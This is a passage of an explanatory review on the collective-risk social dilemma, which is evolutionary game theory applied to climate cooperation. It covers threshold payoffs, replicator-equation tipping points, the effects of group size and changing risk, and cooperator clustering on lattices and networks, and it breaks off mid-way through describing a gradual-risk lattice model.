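# The collective-risk social dilemma on networks: how the pattern of ties affects whether groups avert a shared catastrophe

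## The game, and what it means to play it on a network

The collective-risk social dilemma is a game in which the members of a group pay into a common fund, and if the fund falls short of a target, everyone in the group may lose whatever money they kept. Manfred Milinski and his colleagues introduced it in 2008 as a laboratory model of dangerous climate change. Countries face a similar problem. Each pays to cut its own emissions, everyone shares the benefit, and an effort that falls short of what is needed may achieve nothing. Researchers have since extended the game from single groups to large populations, mostly simulated, whose members belong to several groups at once. These overlapping memberships form a network, and researchers study how far its shape affects the chance that groups avert the loss.

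### The 2008 experiment

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2018) describes the original design. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, knowing what each of the others paid in the previous round. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, an average of €20 per player, the players keep their remaining money and the organisers spend the fund on a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If it holds less, the players lose their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

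At a 90 per cent risk, half the groups reached €120 and the others narrowly missed it. At 50 and 10 per cent, the groups generally failed.

A player who pays a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20. In a group where nobody pays anything, a player can expect to keep €4 on average at 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Groups therefore clearly stood to gain from reaching the target only at 90 per cent. At 50 per cent, success replaced a gamble with a certain sum of the same average value, and at 10 per cent it left players worse off on average. The failures at the two lower risks are therefore not very surprising, but those at 90 per cent are, because the groups had a strong reason to succeed and had already contributed most of the money needed. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) point out in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk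 Dilemma* that a narrow miss is the worst outcome, because the players have given up nearly half their money and will probably lose the rest.

The finding that half the groups succeed does not always hold. When Vicens and colleagues repeated the 90 per cent version with the same sums at a public fair in Barcelona, every group reached the target.

### The one-shot version

Ten rounds with three possible payments allow an enormous number of strategies, so most of the theory uses a simpler game that Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, set out. There is one round and there are two choices. Each of the N members of a group starts with an endowment b. A cooperator pays a fixed fraction c of it, and a defector pays nothing. The group needs at least M cooperators, and M is its success threshold. If k is the number of cooperators in the group, the average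 payoffs are:

- defector: b if k is at least M, and (1 − r)b if k is less than M
- cooperator: the same amount, minus cb

Here r is the risk, the probability that a group which misses its threshold loses its endowments. (There is a small departure from the laboratory game in the second line. A cooperator whose group suffers the loss ends up at −cb, where a player in the experiment would end up at zero. This keeps the algebra simple, and it matters little as long as c is small.)

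Suppose b is 100, c is 0.1 and r is 0.9, in a group of six that needs three cooperators. A player's best choice then depends on what the other five do.

| Cooperators among the other five | Payoff from defecting | Payoff from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 100 | 90 |

If three or more others already cooperate, the group is safe and a further payment is wasted. This is the free-rider problem, since everyone would like to be among the three who do not pay. If none or only one of the others cooperates, the payment is wasted because the group will fail anyway. This is a coordination problem, since a player who would gladly pay as the third cooperator has no reason to pay as the first. A player gains by cooperating only when exactly M − 1 of the others cooperate. The player then spends cb to remove an expected loss of rb. The ratio of the two, c/r,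 is called the cost-to-risk ratio and is about 0.11 in the example.

It seems right to say that the one-shot game has two kinds of equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no player gains by changing course alone. Nobody pays in one kind, and exactly M players pay in the other. Santos and Pacheco write instead that rational players would defect, since defectors always earn more than cooperators in the same group. They do earn more, but a player deciding what to do has to compare their own payoffs from cooperating and defecting. The third cooperator in the table earns 10 less than the free riders in the same group, but would lose 80 by becoming one.

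Abou Chakra and Traulsen find the same structure in the ten-round game, where any set of contributions that adds up to exactly the target is an equilibrium, provided that no player pays so much that paying nothing would be better. The contributions need not be fair: at a 90 per cent risk, it is an equilibrium for four players to pay €30 each and two to pay nothing, because each of the four keeps €10 and could expect only €4 by paying nothing.

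An ordinary public goods game has no such turning point. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) gives the standard form, in which each cooperator puts one unit into a pool, the pool is multiplied by a fixed factor, and all members share the result equally. If five people play and the factor is 3, each unit contributed returns three fifths of a unit to the contributor, however many others contribute. Defecting is therefore always the better choice, and there is nothing to coordinate.

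*Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* draws the contrast slightly differently, describing the usual game as sharing a benefit and the collective-risk game as preventing a loss. This distinction may well matter to people in a laboratory, but it makes no difference in the payoffs above, since everyone starts from (1 − r)b and a group that reaches its threshold gains rb per member. Mathematically, the two games differ in the threshold. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports a matching result from experiments, in which fear of crossing a dangerous threshold could turn a climate negotiation into a coordination game.

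The one-shot version leaves out timing. Abou Chakra and Traulsen simulated the full game with players who could adjust their payments to the total collected so far. When the risk was high, the behaviour that came to dominate was paying nothing in the first half of the game and the whole fair share in the second. A single-round model cannot represent this waiting or the narrow misses it might lead to.

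### How behaviour spreads

Most of the models do not assume that players work out their best move. They assume that players copy each other. At each step the simulation picks a player at random, call her i, and a second player j, and compares their payoffs f. Player i then adopts j's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(f_j − f_i)])

This is the imitation rule, which physicists know as the Fermi function. β sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. At β = 0 a player copies the other with probability one half, whatever their payoffs. At very high values players almost always copy someone who earns more and almost never copy someone who earns less. Santos and Pacheco use β = 5. With that value and an endowment of 1, a defector with a payoff of 0.1 who compares itself with a cooperator on 0.9 will switch about 98 times in 100, while a cooperator on 0.9 who compares itself with a defector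 on 1.0 will switch about 62 times in 100. Mistakes are therefore fairly common when the difference in payoffs is small. Many models also let players occasionally change strategy at random, so that neither behaviour dies out permanently.

In that example, free riders in a successful group earn more than the cooperators who saved it, so copying within the group spreads defection. Copying between groups can spread cooperation instead, because a cooperator in a group that succeeded earns far more than a defector in one that failed. Who meets whom determines how often each comparison occurs, and this is the basic reason to expect networks to matter.

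The simplest assumption is a randomly mixed population, where chance alone decides who plays together and anyone may copy anyone. A player's payoff is then the average over all the groups that chance might produce. If the cost-to-risk ratio is low enough, cooperation dies out when the fraction of cooperators starts below the tipping share, xL. If it starts above xL, the fraction settles at a stable level, the lasting share, xR, where some players still defect.

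The success threshold is the number of cooperators a group needs under the rules of the game, whereas the tipping share is a fraction of the whole population that results from the copying process. In the example from the table, a group needs three cooperators, which is half of its members. For the same values, Santos and Pacheco's equations give a tipping share of about 13 per cent and a lasting share of about 72 per cent. Requiring four cooperators instead of three raises the tipping share to 28 per cent and the lasting share to 87 per cent, so cooperation is harder to start but more widespread once it has started.

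Neither share directly measures how many groups are safe. Pacheco, Vasconcelos and Santos (2014), in *Climate change governance, cooperation and self-organization*, measure this with group achievement, the average fraction of groups that reach their success threshold, weighted by the time the population spends at each level of cooperation. In the example with M = 3, randomly drawn groups of six would succeed only about 3 per cent of the time when the population is exactly at its tipping share, and about 95 per cent of the time at the lasting share. A population can therefore be moving towards widespread cooperation while nearly all of its groups are still failing.

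### From ties to groups

A network consists of players and the ties between them. A player's degree is the number of ties they have, and their neighbours are the players they are tied to. On a lattice, or regular grid, every player has the same degree, which is three on a honeycomb and four on a square grid. In a scale-free network, most players have few ties and a handful of hubs have a great many. Santos and Pacheco build their scale-free networks with the standard Barabási–Albert model. New players arrive one at a time, and each forms three ties, choosing existing players with probability proportional to the number of ties they already have, so players who are well connected early on tend to gain more ties. The resulting networks have 500 players and an average degree of six.

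A tie joins only two players, but the game is played in groups, so models usually form one group around each player, made up of that player and all their neighbours. If Ana has three neighbours, Ben, Carla and Dev, she plays in four groups, one centred on herself and one centred on each neighbour. The group centred on Ben also includes his other neighbours. In general, a player with k neighbours is in k + 1 groups. In Santos and Pacheco's model, Ana uses the same strategy in all of her games, and her payoff is the total from all of them.

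This construction puts Ana in groups with people to whom she has no tie. On a honeycomb lattice, she shares groups with her three neighbours and with six people two steps away, so nine other people affect her payoff. Perc and colleagues stress these indirect links because they make group games behave differently from games between pairs on the same lattice.

On an uneven network, group sizes also vary with the players' degrees. A hub with 60 neighbours is at the centre of a group of 61 and plays 61 games. If every group needs three cooperators, that large group needs only about one member in twenty to cooperate, while the smallest groups in Santos and Pacheco's networks, which have four members, need three quarters of theirs. A modeller can avoid this by raising M in proportion to group size, but results about hubs may depend on which rule the modeller chooses.

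A more basic objection is that real groups are often not neighbourhoods. *Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions* (2026) argues that a network of pairs does not define groups unambiguously. Perc and colleagues illustrate the problem with six people who work together in four groups. If every two people who collaborate are joined by a tie, one person is tied to all the other five. Rebuilding the groups from the neighbourhoods then gives six groups, one of which contains everybody, and the original four cannot be recovered.

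A hypergraph avoids the problem by recording the groups themselves. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a hyperedge as a tie that can join any number of players, not just two. Each hyperedge is one group playing one game. A player's hyperdegree, the counterpart of degree, is the number of hyperedges to which that player belongs. Group size and number of memberships can then vary separately, whereas in the neighbourhood construction anyone with many memberships is also at the centre of a large group.

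### Three things a network can govern

"The network" in these studies can refer to any of three relations, and some apparent disagreements between results may come from mixing them up.

Most obviously, the network determines who shares a loss. *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity* (2022) uses the term "interaction graph" for the ties that determine whose choices affect whose payoff. In the neighbourhood game, each group faces its own risk, so Ana's group may lose its stake while Ben's does not. That fits local disasters better than a single global climate.

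The same work uses the term "replacement graph" for who copies whom. Most models use one set of ties for both sharing losses and copying, but even then a player may share losses with more people than she copies. Ana on her honeycomb shares possible losses with nine people and copies only three. The two sets of ties can also be different. A country may share a river basin with its neighbours and take its policies from richer countries on another continent. Lin and colleagues kept the groups fixed and varied only how many groups, and how many members of each, a player consults before copying. This changed the conditions under which cooperation succeeded.

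The last relation is who sees or talks to whom. The imitation models have very little of this, since a player learns only one other player's strategy and payoff. People in experiments watch each other's payments as the rounds go by, and sometimes they may talk. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment in which communication led to better outcomes. The 2008 game had no separate networks, because the six people who watched each other were the same six who stood to lose together, and they belonged to no other group. When the relations differ, evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. A hub in a simulation shares in many possible losses and may be copied by many other players, whereas a laboratory participant with many conversation partners might be in neither position.

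## Mathematical analysis when groups form at random

A very large, randomly mixed population is the simplest case to analyse because a single number, the fraction x of cooperators, describes all of it. Santos and Pacheco worked out when cooperation can survive in such a population. They used the result as the baseline for their simulations with hubs, since judging whether a network helps requires knowing how well a population would do without one.

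### The chance of making the difference

As the one-shot game showed, paying cb makes a difference only if exactly M − 1 of the other N − 1 members cooperate, and it then removes an expected loss of rb. When chance fills the group, the probability of this situation is

Γ(x) = C(N − 1, M − 1) · x^(M−1) · (1 − x)^(N−M)

Here x^(M−1) is the probability that M − 1 particular members all cooperate, (1 − x)^(N−M) is the probability that the rest all defect, and C(N − 1, M − 1) is the number of ways to choose which members are the cooperators. The average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, f_C and f_D, therefore differ by

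f_C − f_D = b[rΓ(x) − c]

Cooperators earn more than defectors when Γ(x) is greater than the cost-to-risk ratio, c/r.

In a randomly formed group of six that needs three cooperators, a player's choice determines whether the group succeeds only if exactly two of the other five cooperate. The chance of this is about 2 per cent when 5 per cent of the population cooperates, 35 per cent when 40 per cent does, and less than 1 per cent when 90 per cent does.

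Players can follow the imitation rule without knowing any of this. If cooperators' contributions bring their groups up to the threshold often enough, cooperators earn more on average than defectors, and other players tend to copy them.

### Where the tipping and lasting shares come from

When the population is very large and payoffs have only a weak effect on copying, the imitation rule leads to a standard formula called the replicator equation. Apart from a constant that sets the speed, it is

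dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

The factor x(1 − x) reflects how often a cooperator and a defector meet, since copying changes nothing when two players behave alike. The fraction of cooperators stops changing at x = 0, at x = 1, and at any point in between where Γ(x) = c/r, called an interior equilibrium.

For any threshold M from 2 to N − 1, Γ(x) is zero when nobody cooperates and when everybody does. Its slope has the same sign as (M − 1) − (N − 1)x, so the curve rises until x = (M − 1)/(N − 1) and then falls. The equilibria are the points where the curve meets a horizontal line at height c/r.

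If the line lies above the peak, cooperators earn less than defectors at every value of x. There is then no interior equilibrium, and cooperation dies out from any starting point.

If the line just touches the peak, there is one equilibrium. A share of cooperators that starts above this point falls to it, but any further drop takes the share to zero, so Santos and Pacheco classify the point as unstable.

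If the line lies below the peak, it crosses the curve twice. The crossing on the rising side is the tipping share, xL. Slightly more cooperators there make each contribution more likely to matter, which attracts still more cooperators, while slightly fewer have the opposite effect. The crossing on the falling side is the lasting share, xR. Extra cooperators there make each contribution less likely to matter, so some players switch to defecting and the share falls back. Full cooperation is not stable, because a single defector among cooperators avoids the cost of contributing without endangering anyone.

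With N = 6 and M = 3, the formula becomes Γ(x) = 10x²(1 − x)³, which peaks at about 0.346 when x = 0.4. If a contribution costs a tenth of the endowment (c = 0.1), cooperation can last only if r is above 0.1/0.346, or about 0.29. At r = 0.3, the tipping share is 34 per cent and the lasting share is 46 per cent. These shares are 20 and 63 per cent at r = 0.5, and 12 and 74 per cent at r = 1. Higher risk therefore makes cooperation both easier to start and more widespread.

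The lasting share appears suddenly, at 40 per cent, when r passes 0.29, rather than growing from zero as the risk rises. A population that has settled just above 40 per cent could lose all its cooperators after a small fall in risk. Restoring the old risk would not bring them back, because the population would then be below its tipping share.

The cost in this example is lower than in the 2008 experiment, where a fair share was half the endowment, so these figures are not predictions for that game.

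### Raising the success threshold

The same calculation gives the following results for groups of six with c = 0.1 and r = 1. The last column is the probability that a randomly drawn group reaches its threshold once the population has settled at the lasting share.

| Success threshold M | Tipping share | Lasting share | Groups that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 37% | 94% |
| 2 | 2% | 57% | 94% |
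| 3 | 12% | 74% | 95% |
| 4 | 26% | 88% | 97% |
| 5 | 43% | 98% | 99% |
| 6 | 63% | 100% | 100% |

Both shares rise with the threshold. A higher threshold gives cooperators more reason to keep contributing, because even a group with many cooperators has few contributions to spare, but it also leaves cooperators little chance of reaching the threshold when they are rare. Raising the threshold from two to five increases the success rate only from 94 to 99 per cent, while the share of the population that must cooperate before cooperation can grow rises from 2 to 43 per cent.

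The two extreme thresholds behave differently from the others. If one cooperator is enough, a lone cooperator always determines whether its group succeeds, so cooperation can spread even when cooperators are very rare, and there is no tipping share. If all six members must cooperate, a single defector makes the group miss the threshold, and full cooperation becomes stable.

A higher threshold does not always require a higher risk. At c = 0.1, the lowest workable risk is 0.24 for thresholds of two and five, where Γ peaks at 0.41, and 0.29 for thresholds of three and four, where Γ peaks at 0.35. The main difficulty with a high threshold is starting with enough cooperators.

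### Why larger groups do worse

Group size matters in a way that depends on what happens to the threshold. Suppose first that half the members must always cooperate, so that M = N/2. With c = 0.1, and with r = 1 in the last three columns, the equations give:

| Group size N | Peak of Γ | Lowest workable risk | Tipping share | Lasting share | Groups that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 4% | 80% | 97% |
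| 6 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 12% | 74% | 95% |
| 12 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 27% | 65% | 91% |
| 24 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 38% | 58% | 85% |
| 48 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 45% | 53% | 71% |

Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. A player's contribution is decisive only when the number of other cooperators takes one particular value, and any particular value is less likely in a larger group. For large groups, the highest probability of being decisive is roughly 0.8 divided by the square root of N − 1, so a player in a group four times as large has about half the chance. In groups of 48, cooperation survives only if failure is almost certain to bring disaster and at least 45 per cent of the population cooperates at the start.

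If two cooperators are enough whatever the size of the group, the lasting share falls even more steeply, from 80 per cent in groups of four to 7 per cent in groups of 48. The tipping share falls too, from about 4 per cent to well under 1 per cent. Santos and Pacheco conclude that larger groups inhibit cooperation under both rules. This is true of the fraction of cooperators, but a group of 48 needs a much smaller fraction to succeed. At the lasting share, 88 per cent of the large groups still succeed, compared with 97 per cent of the small ones. The large groups also spend far less on contributions. With an endowment of 1, the average payoff is about 0.89 in groups of four and 0.87 in groups of 48, but only about 0.65 in groups of 48 that need 24 cooperators.

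The case for small groups is therefore strong only when the required effort grows with group size. Santos and Pacheco think larger groups may well need more cooperators to achieve the same reduction in emissions, and they recommend local agreements. That advice faces further problems, however, because everyone shares the same climate.

All of these results assume a sharp threshold. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, studied groups whose risk falls gradually as contributions rise. Each player may give any part of the endowment, and at equilibrium everyone gives the same amount. In the simplest version, the risk falls linearly from 100 per cent when nobody gives anything to zero when everybody gives everything. The group would do best if each player gave half. But a player who gives more pays for the whole increase,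 while the entire group shares the reduction in risk, so at equilibrium each player in a group of N gives only 1/(N + 1) of the endowment. In a group of six this is a seventh, and the group still faces an 86 per cent chance of losing the rest.

A steeper curve can support higher contributions. With an S-shaped curve and five players, doubling the steepness raised the equilibrium contribution from 44 to 63 per cent of the endowment. Hagel and colleagues show that the relative steepness needed to support a given contribution grows in proportion to the number of players. In their game, a sharp threshold, which is the extreme case, can support an equilibrium in a group of any size if the risk is high enough.

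This is consistent with the table, where a sharp threshold does not protect large groups, because the two cases differ in whether players can be certain that their contributions are decisive. In the game of Hagel and colleagues, everyone gives the same amount at the equilibrium, so each player's contribution is certain to be decisive when the group stands exactly at the threshold. When groups of cooperators and defectors form at random, the number of cooperators varies from group to group, and most players are in groups that have either too few or more than enough.

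### Chance and error in small populations

Chance effects average out in an infinite population, but in a small one the share of cooperators can drift up or down because of who happens to copy whom, and it can cross the tipping share by accident. Santos and Pacheco examined this in populations of Z = 50, with groups of six, a threshold of three and c = 0.1. At each step, the selected player has a 1 per cent chance of switching strategy by mistake instead of following the imitation rule.

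Because of these errors, the population never settles permanently, so Santos and Pacheco calculated the stationary distribution, the long-run fraction of time the population spends at each number of cooperators. At high risk, cooperators are in the majority most of the time, however many there were at the start. They conclude that chance makes the tipping share irrelevant.

This conclusion seems to depend heavily on the chosen numbers. At r = 1, the tipping share of 12 per cent is only six of the 50 players. When the population has a single cooperator, who earns less than everyone else, the paper's formulas give a 1.7 per cent probability that the number of cooperators rises to two at the next step and a 1.2 per cent probability that it falls to zero. More than half of the 1.7 per cent comes from errors, because 49 defectors can become cooperators by mistake and only one cooperator can become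 a defector that way.

In a very large population with the same error rate, the formulas give a stable level at about 5 per cent cooperators and a tipping share of about 9 per cent. Errors narrow the gap between the two but do not close it, and in a population of millions, chance alone would hardly ever raise the share of cooperators from one to the other. The result is therefore more relevant to a few dozen negotiating parties than to a whole society.

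Santos and Pacheco repeated the calculation for groups of 4, 8, 12, 24 and 48 in the same population of 50. Cooperation was again most common in the small groups under both threshold rules. Groups of 48 contain nearly the whole population, so they approximate a single summit that everyone attends.

### When the risk can change

The models discussed so far treat the risk as a fixed number. In four more recent models it varies, either because behaviour affects it or because it differs from one game to the next. All four assume random mixing, so they extend the baseline but provide no evidence about the effect of networks.

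Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game*, assume that defectors raise the risk and cooperators lower it. The fraction of cooperators follows the replicator equation as before, while the risk follows

dr/dt = r(1 − r)[u(1 − x) − x]

where u is the rate at which defectors raise the risk, relative to the rate at which cooperators lower it. The risk stops changing when x = u/(1 + u). For the fraction of cooperators to stop changing as well, the risk has to be at the level where contributing just pays for itself. With u = 2, N = 6, M = 3, c = 0.1 and an endowment of 1, both conditions hold when two thirds of the population cooperates and r is about 0.61.

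Liu and colleagues prove that this mix is stable if u is greater than (M − 1)/(N − M), or equivalently, if u/(1 + u) lies to the right of the peak of Γ. There, extra cooperators reduce the incentive to cooperate, so the population corrects itself. The lasting share under a fixed risk is stable for a similar reason.

The condition means that cooperation can fail even when cooperators lower the risk faster than defectors raise it. With u = 0.5, they lower it twice as fast, but the balance point is at one third, to the left of the peak at 0.4, and every simulated population ended with no cooperators and the highest possible risk. The risk begins to fall as soon as a third of the players cooperate, and the incentive to cooperate falls with it. Cooperation then collapses, and by the time the risk is high again, too few cooperators remain for a recovery. At the borderline value of u = 2/3, some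 populations cycled instead, with cooperation and risk rising and falling in turn. With u = 4, the risk climbed to its maximum even though most players cooperated, and the successful populations settled at the lasting share of 74 per cent cooperators, as they would with a fixed risk of 1.

Even when the stable mix exists, whether a population reaches it depends on its starting conditions. At u = 2, a population that began with 40 per cent cooperators and a risk of 0.3 reached the mix, while one that began with 10 per cent cooperators and a risk of 0.1 collapsed. Liu and colleagues found the same types of outcome in a version where the risk responds sharply once cooperation passes a certain level. In both versions, full defection at maximum risk is always stable because Γ is zero at x = 0 for any threshold above one. A lone cooperator gains no advantage even when disaster is certain, since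 one contribution cannot prevent it.

Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, let the cost of cooperating vary too. The cost rises with defection and risk and falls as more players cooperate, much as a clean technology may become cheaper when more countries use it. In their examples, groups of eight need five cooperators, the endowment is 2, and the cost lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Full defection, with risk and cost both at their highest, is again always stable. Depending on how strongly cooperation, risk and cost affect each other, there may also be one or two stable outcomes in which cooperation survives, at either the lowest or the highest cost.

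Wang and colleagues suggest that a temporary subsidy might therefore have a permanent effect. The equation for Γ shows roughly how. If the risk stays at 1, the tipping share is about 36 per cent at the highest cost and 24 per cent at the lowest. A population with 30 per cent cooperators would lose them at the high cost and gain more at the low one. Once cooperation had passed 36 per cent, it could survive the end of the subsidy. Wang and colleagues also found that a higher threshold raises the lasting share and slightly improves the success rate, but reduces the range of starting points that lead to cooperation. The same trade-off occurs in groups of six with a fixed risk.

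In both of these models, players respond to payoffs and never observe the risk directly. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty*, add adaptive players, who pay a fee to learn the risk and cooperate only if it is at least as high as their personal tolerance level. The risk in each game is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Adaptive players compete with players who always cooperate or always defect in a population of 60, with groups of six, a threshold of three and c = 0.1.

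Adaptive players with a tolerance of 0.2 cooperate in 80 per cent of games, and their presence raises both average cooperation and group achievement. With a tolerance of 0.6 or 0.8, they defect in most games and both measures fall. A higher fee then helps, because it makes these players less successful and leaves more room for unconditional cooperators. However, adaptive players do best for themselves at a tolerance of around 0.5, which is not the level that most benefits their groups. Better information about a danger may therefore spread through a population without making it much safer. As in the basic model, larger groups cooperate less.

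In *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) separate protection from ordinary cooperation. Players form groups of five for a public goods game in which each defector raises the chance of a disaster. If the disaster happens, every member loses 4 units, four times the cost of an ordinary contribution. One defector brings the chance of disaster to about 75 per cent and two bring it to 94 per cent. Some cooperators pay an extra 0.4 to act as protectors. If a group has a quorum of protectors, the chance of disaster falls by a fraction ω for everyone, including the defectors.

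A protector earns more than an ordinary cooperator only if the expected loss avoided by completing the quorum exceeds the extra 0.4. This condition is almost the same as the one for Γ, except that the probability of completing the quorum must also reflect how much danger the group is in. Protection is worth little when there are few other protectors. It is also worth little when nearly everyone is a protector, because the quorum is then safe and few defectors remain to cause a disaster.

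A stable mixture of protectors and defectors becomes possible once the effectiveness ω exceeds 0.525 for a quorum of two, 0.661 for three and 0.832 for four. At ω = 0.7 and a quorum of two, the mixture is 45 per cent protectors and 55 per cent defectors. Full cooperation without protectors and full defection are stable at the same time, so the outcome depends on the starting population.

Making protection more effective cannot help it get started. A single protector among defectors never meets a quorum of two or more, and so pays the extra cost for nothing, even if the protection would work perfectly. Li and colleagues suggest that this obstacle may be smaller when players are not randomly mixed, because protectors who are rare overall could still meet the quorum where they are clustered. They add that clustering might also leave some regions permanently protected and others permanently exposed.

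## Simulations in which everyone has the same number of ties

Li and colleagues' point about protectors also applies to ordinary cooperators, who can be rare in the population but still common around each other. This is easiest to study in a regular network, where every player has the same degree. All groups are the same size, all players take part in the same number of games, and there are no hubs, so any difference in outcome from a randomly mixed population must be due to players having fixed neighbours.

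### Why cooperators end up next to each other

Players on a network usually copy their neighbours, so each strategy spreads from one position to the next and forms patches. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, give a formula for the strength of this effect in a very large regular network without triangles, where payoffs only slightly influence copying. If each player has k neighbours and a fraction x of the population cooperates, the probability that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates is

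q = [(k − 2)x + 1] / (k − 1)

When everyone has four neighbours and 10 per cent of people cooperate, the chance that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates, q, is 40 per cent. For a defector's neighbour, the chance is about 7 per cent. In a randomly mixed population, both would be 10 per cent.

Biologists and physicists call the advantage that cooperators gain from clustering together spatial reciprocity. In an ordinary public goods game, clustering helps because cooperators receive much of what other cooperators give. In the collective-risk game, it helps only if enough cooperators are close together to bring their groups up to the success threshold.

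### A straight border between cooperators and defectors

The payoffs of the one-shot game show how a patch of cooperators can grow. In the following illustration, which is not a published result, a straight vertical line divides a square lattice, with cooperators on the left and defectors on the right. Each player belongs to five groups of five, one centred on the player and one on each neighbour, and a group needs three cooperators.

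A cooperator on the border has cooperators above, below and to the left, and a defector to the right. The groups centred on this player and on the players above and below each contain four cooperators, and the group centred on the player to the left contains five. The group centred on the defector contains only one. The border cooperator is therefore in four successful groups and one failed group. The defector across the line is in one successful group, centred on the border cooperator, and four failed ones. Their total payoffs are

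- border cooperator: 4b + (1 − r)b − 5cb
- border defector: b + 4(1 − r)b

The border cooperator earns more than the border defector if 3r is greater than 5c, that is, if c/r is below 0.6. With c = 0.1, r = 0.9 and an endowment of 1, the cooperator earns 3.6 and the defector 1.4. In random groups of the same size, cooperation cannot last if c/r is above 0.375, the peak of Γ(x).

The same count for other thresholds gives:

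| Success threshold M | Successful groups, border cooperator | Successful groups, border defector | Border limit on c/r | Limit in random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

Cooperators along the border earn more than the defectors there at the middle thresholds, but not at the extremes. If one cooperator is enough, the border defector gets nearly all the protection without contributing. If all five must cooperate, every group that spans the border fails, and the border cooperator contributes to five groups, only one of which succeeds. At M = 5 and c/r = 0.3, a randomly mixed population could sustain full cooperation if it started with more than 74 per cent cooperators. On the lattice, defectors along a straight border would earn more than the cooperators beside them,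 however many cooperators there were elsewhere.

The limit of 0.6 is probably too high, because borders do not stay straight. Suppose M is 3 and one border defector switches to cooperating. The new cooperator has defectors on three sides, is in only one successful group, and earns less than the defectors directly above and below it. If cooperators fill part of the new column, the one at the end is in three successful groups and the defector next to it is in two, so the cooperator earns more only if c/r is below 0.2. That defector can also copy the cooperator behind it on the old border, which is in four successful groups. Whether the column fills up therefore depends on which neighbours the players happen to copy.

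### How a cluster gets started

The border calculation assumes a large block of cooperators. As in a randomly mixed population, a single cooperator surrounded by defectors cannot bring any group up to a threshold of three. In a square of four cooperators, each cooperator is in three successful groups, while each defector next to the square is in one, so the cooperators earn more if c/r is below 0.4.

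Chance can easily produce such squares. A lattice of 100 by 100 players whose edges wrap around has 10,000 places for one. If half the players cooperate at the start and their positions are random, about 625 of these places will hold four cooperators. If a tenth cooperate, about one will. In a randomly mixed population with the same group size and threshold, and with c = 0.1 and r = 0.9, cooperation dies out if fewer than 16 per cent of players cooperate at the start. Cooperation might therefore recover on a large lattice from a starting level at which it would die out under random mixing, because one such square may be enough.

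*Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008) connects the growth of cooperation in two-player games to clusters of this kind. How large a cluster has to be depends on the game and the network. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (Segovia-Martin, 2026) studies a two-player game with a strong temptation to defect, in which players always copy their most successful neighbour. On a lattice with eight neighbours per player, only rectangular blocks of at least three by three cooperators survived. On random networks with the same degree, most surviving clusters were stars, each consisting of one cooperator and its eight neighbours.

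*Impact of critical mass on the evolution of cooperation* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2010) provides better evidence for games with a threshold. In its model, group members receive a fixed benefit if enough of them contribute, and nothing otherwise. Since imitation depends only on differences in payoffs, this game is mathematically the same as the one-shot collective-risk game, with the ratio of cost to benefit in place of c/r. The simulations used lattices of 10,000 to a million players, half of whom started as cooperators.

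In groups of 25 with a cost-to-benefit ratio of about 0.07, the results at three thresholds were very different:

- With a threshold of 2, a moderate share of cooperators survived, scattered among the defectors.
- With a threshold of 17, cooperators died out in many places, but the remaining clusters spread until they had taken over most of the lattice.
- With a threshold of 22, cooperators were extinct after about 100 rounds of updating.

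Szolnoki and Perc explain this by dividing cooperators into active ones, whose groups reach the threshold, and inactive ones, whose contributions are wasted. At a low threshold, nearly all cooperators are active, but they gain nothing from having more cooperators nearby. At a very high threshold, nearly all are inactive. The few active clusters cannot spread because too many defectors along the edge would have to start cooperating at about the same time, while a single cooperator who defects can bring a cluster below the threshold. At intermediate thresholds, active clusters are secure and can grow.

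For a threshold of 17, the equation for random groups gives a tipping share of about 53 per cent. A very large, randomly mixed population that started with 50 per cent cooperators would therefore lose them, whereas the lattice became highly cooperative. This seems to be good evidence that local clusters can let cooperation spread from a share that would be too low in random groups. Clusters are not always enough, since cooperation still failed at a threshold of 22, where the tipping share in random groups is about 74 per cent.

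Under random mixing, a higher threshold always raises the lasting share of cooperators, but on these networks cooperation was highest at an intermediate threshold. Szolnoki and Perc found the same pattern for several group sizes on square and triangular lattices. They also checked random networks in which everyone had four neighbours.

### Sharp risk and gradual risk

In the threshold games above, a group that misses by one contribution is in as much danger as a group that contributes nothing. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Averting group failures in collective-risk social dilemmas*, asked what happens on a lattice when the risk depends on the size of the shortfall. They placed 10,000 players on a 100 by 100 square lattice, with half of them cooperating at the start. Each player took part in five groups of five, received an endowment of 1 and copied neighbours according to the imitation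 rule. If a group had S cooperators and a target of T, its members lost their endowments with probability

r = tanh[h(T − S)] if S is less than T, and 0 otherwise

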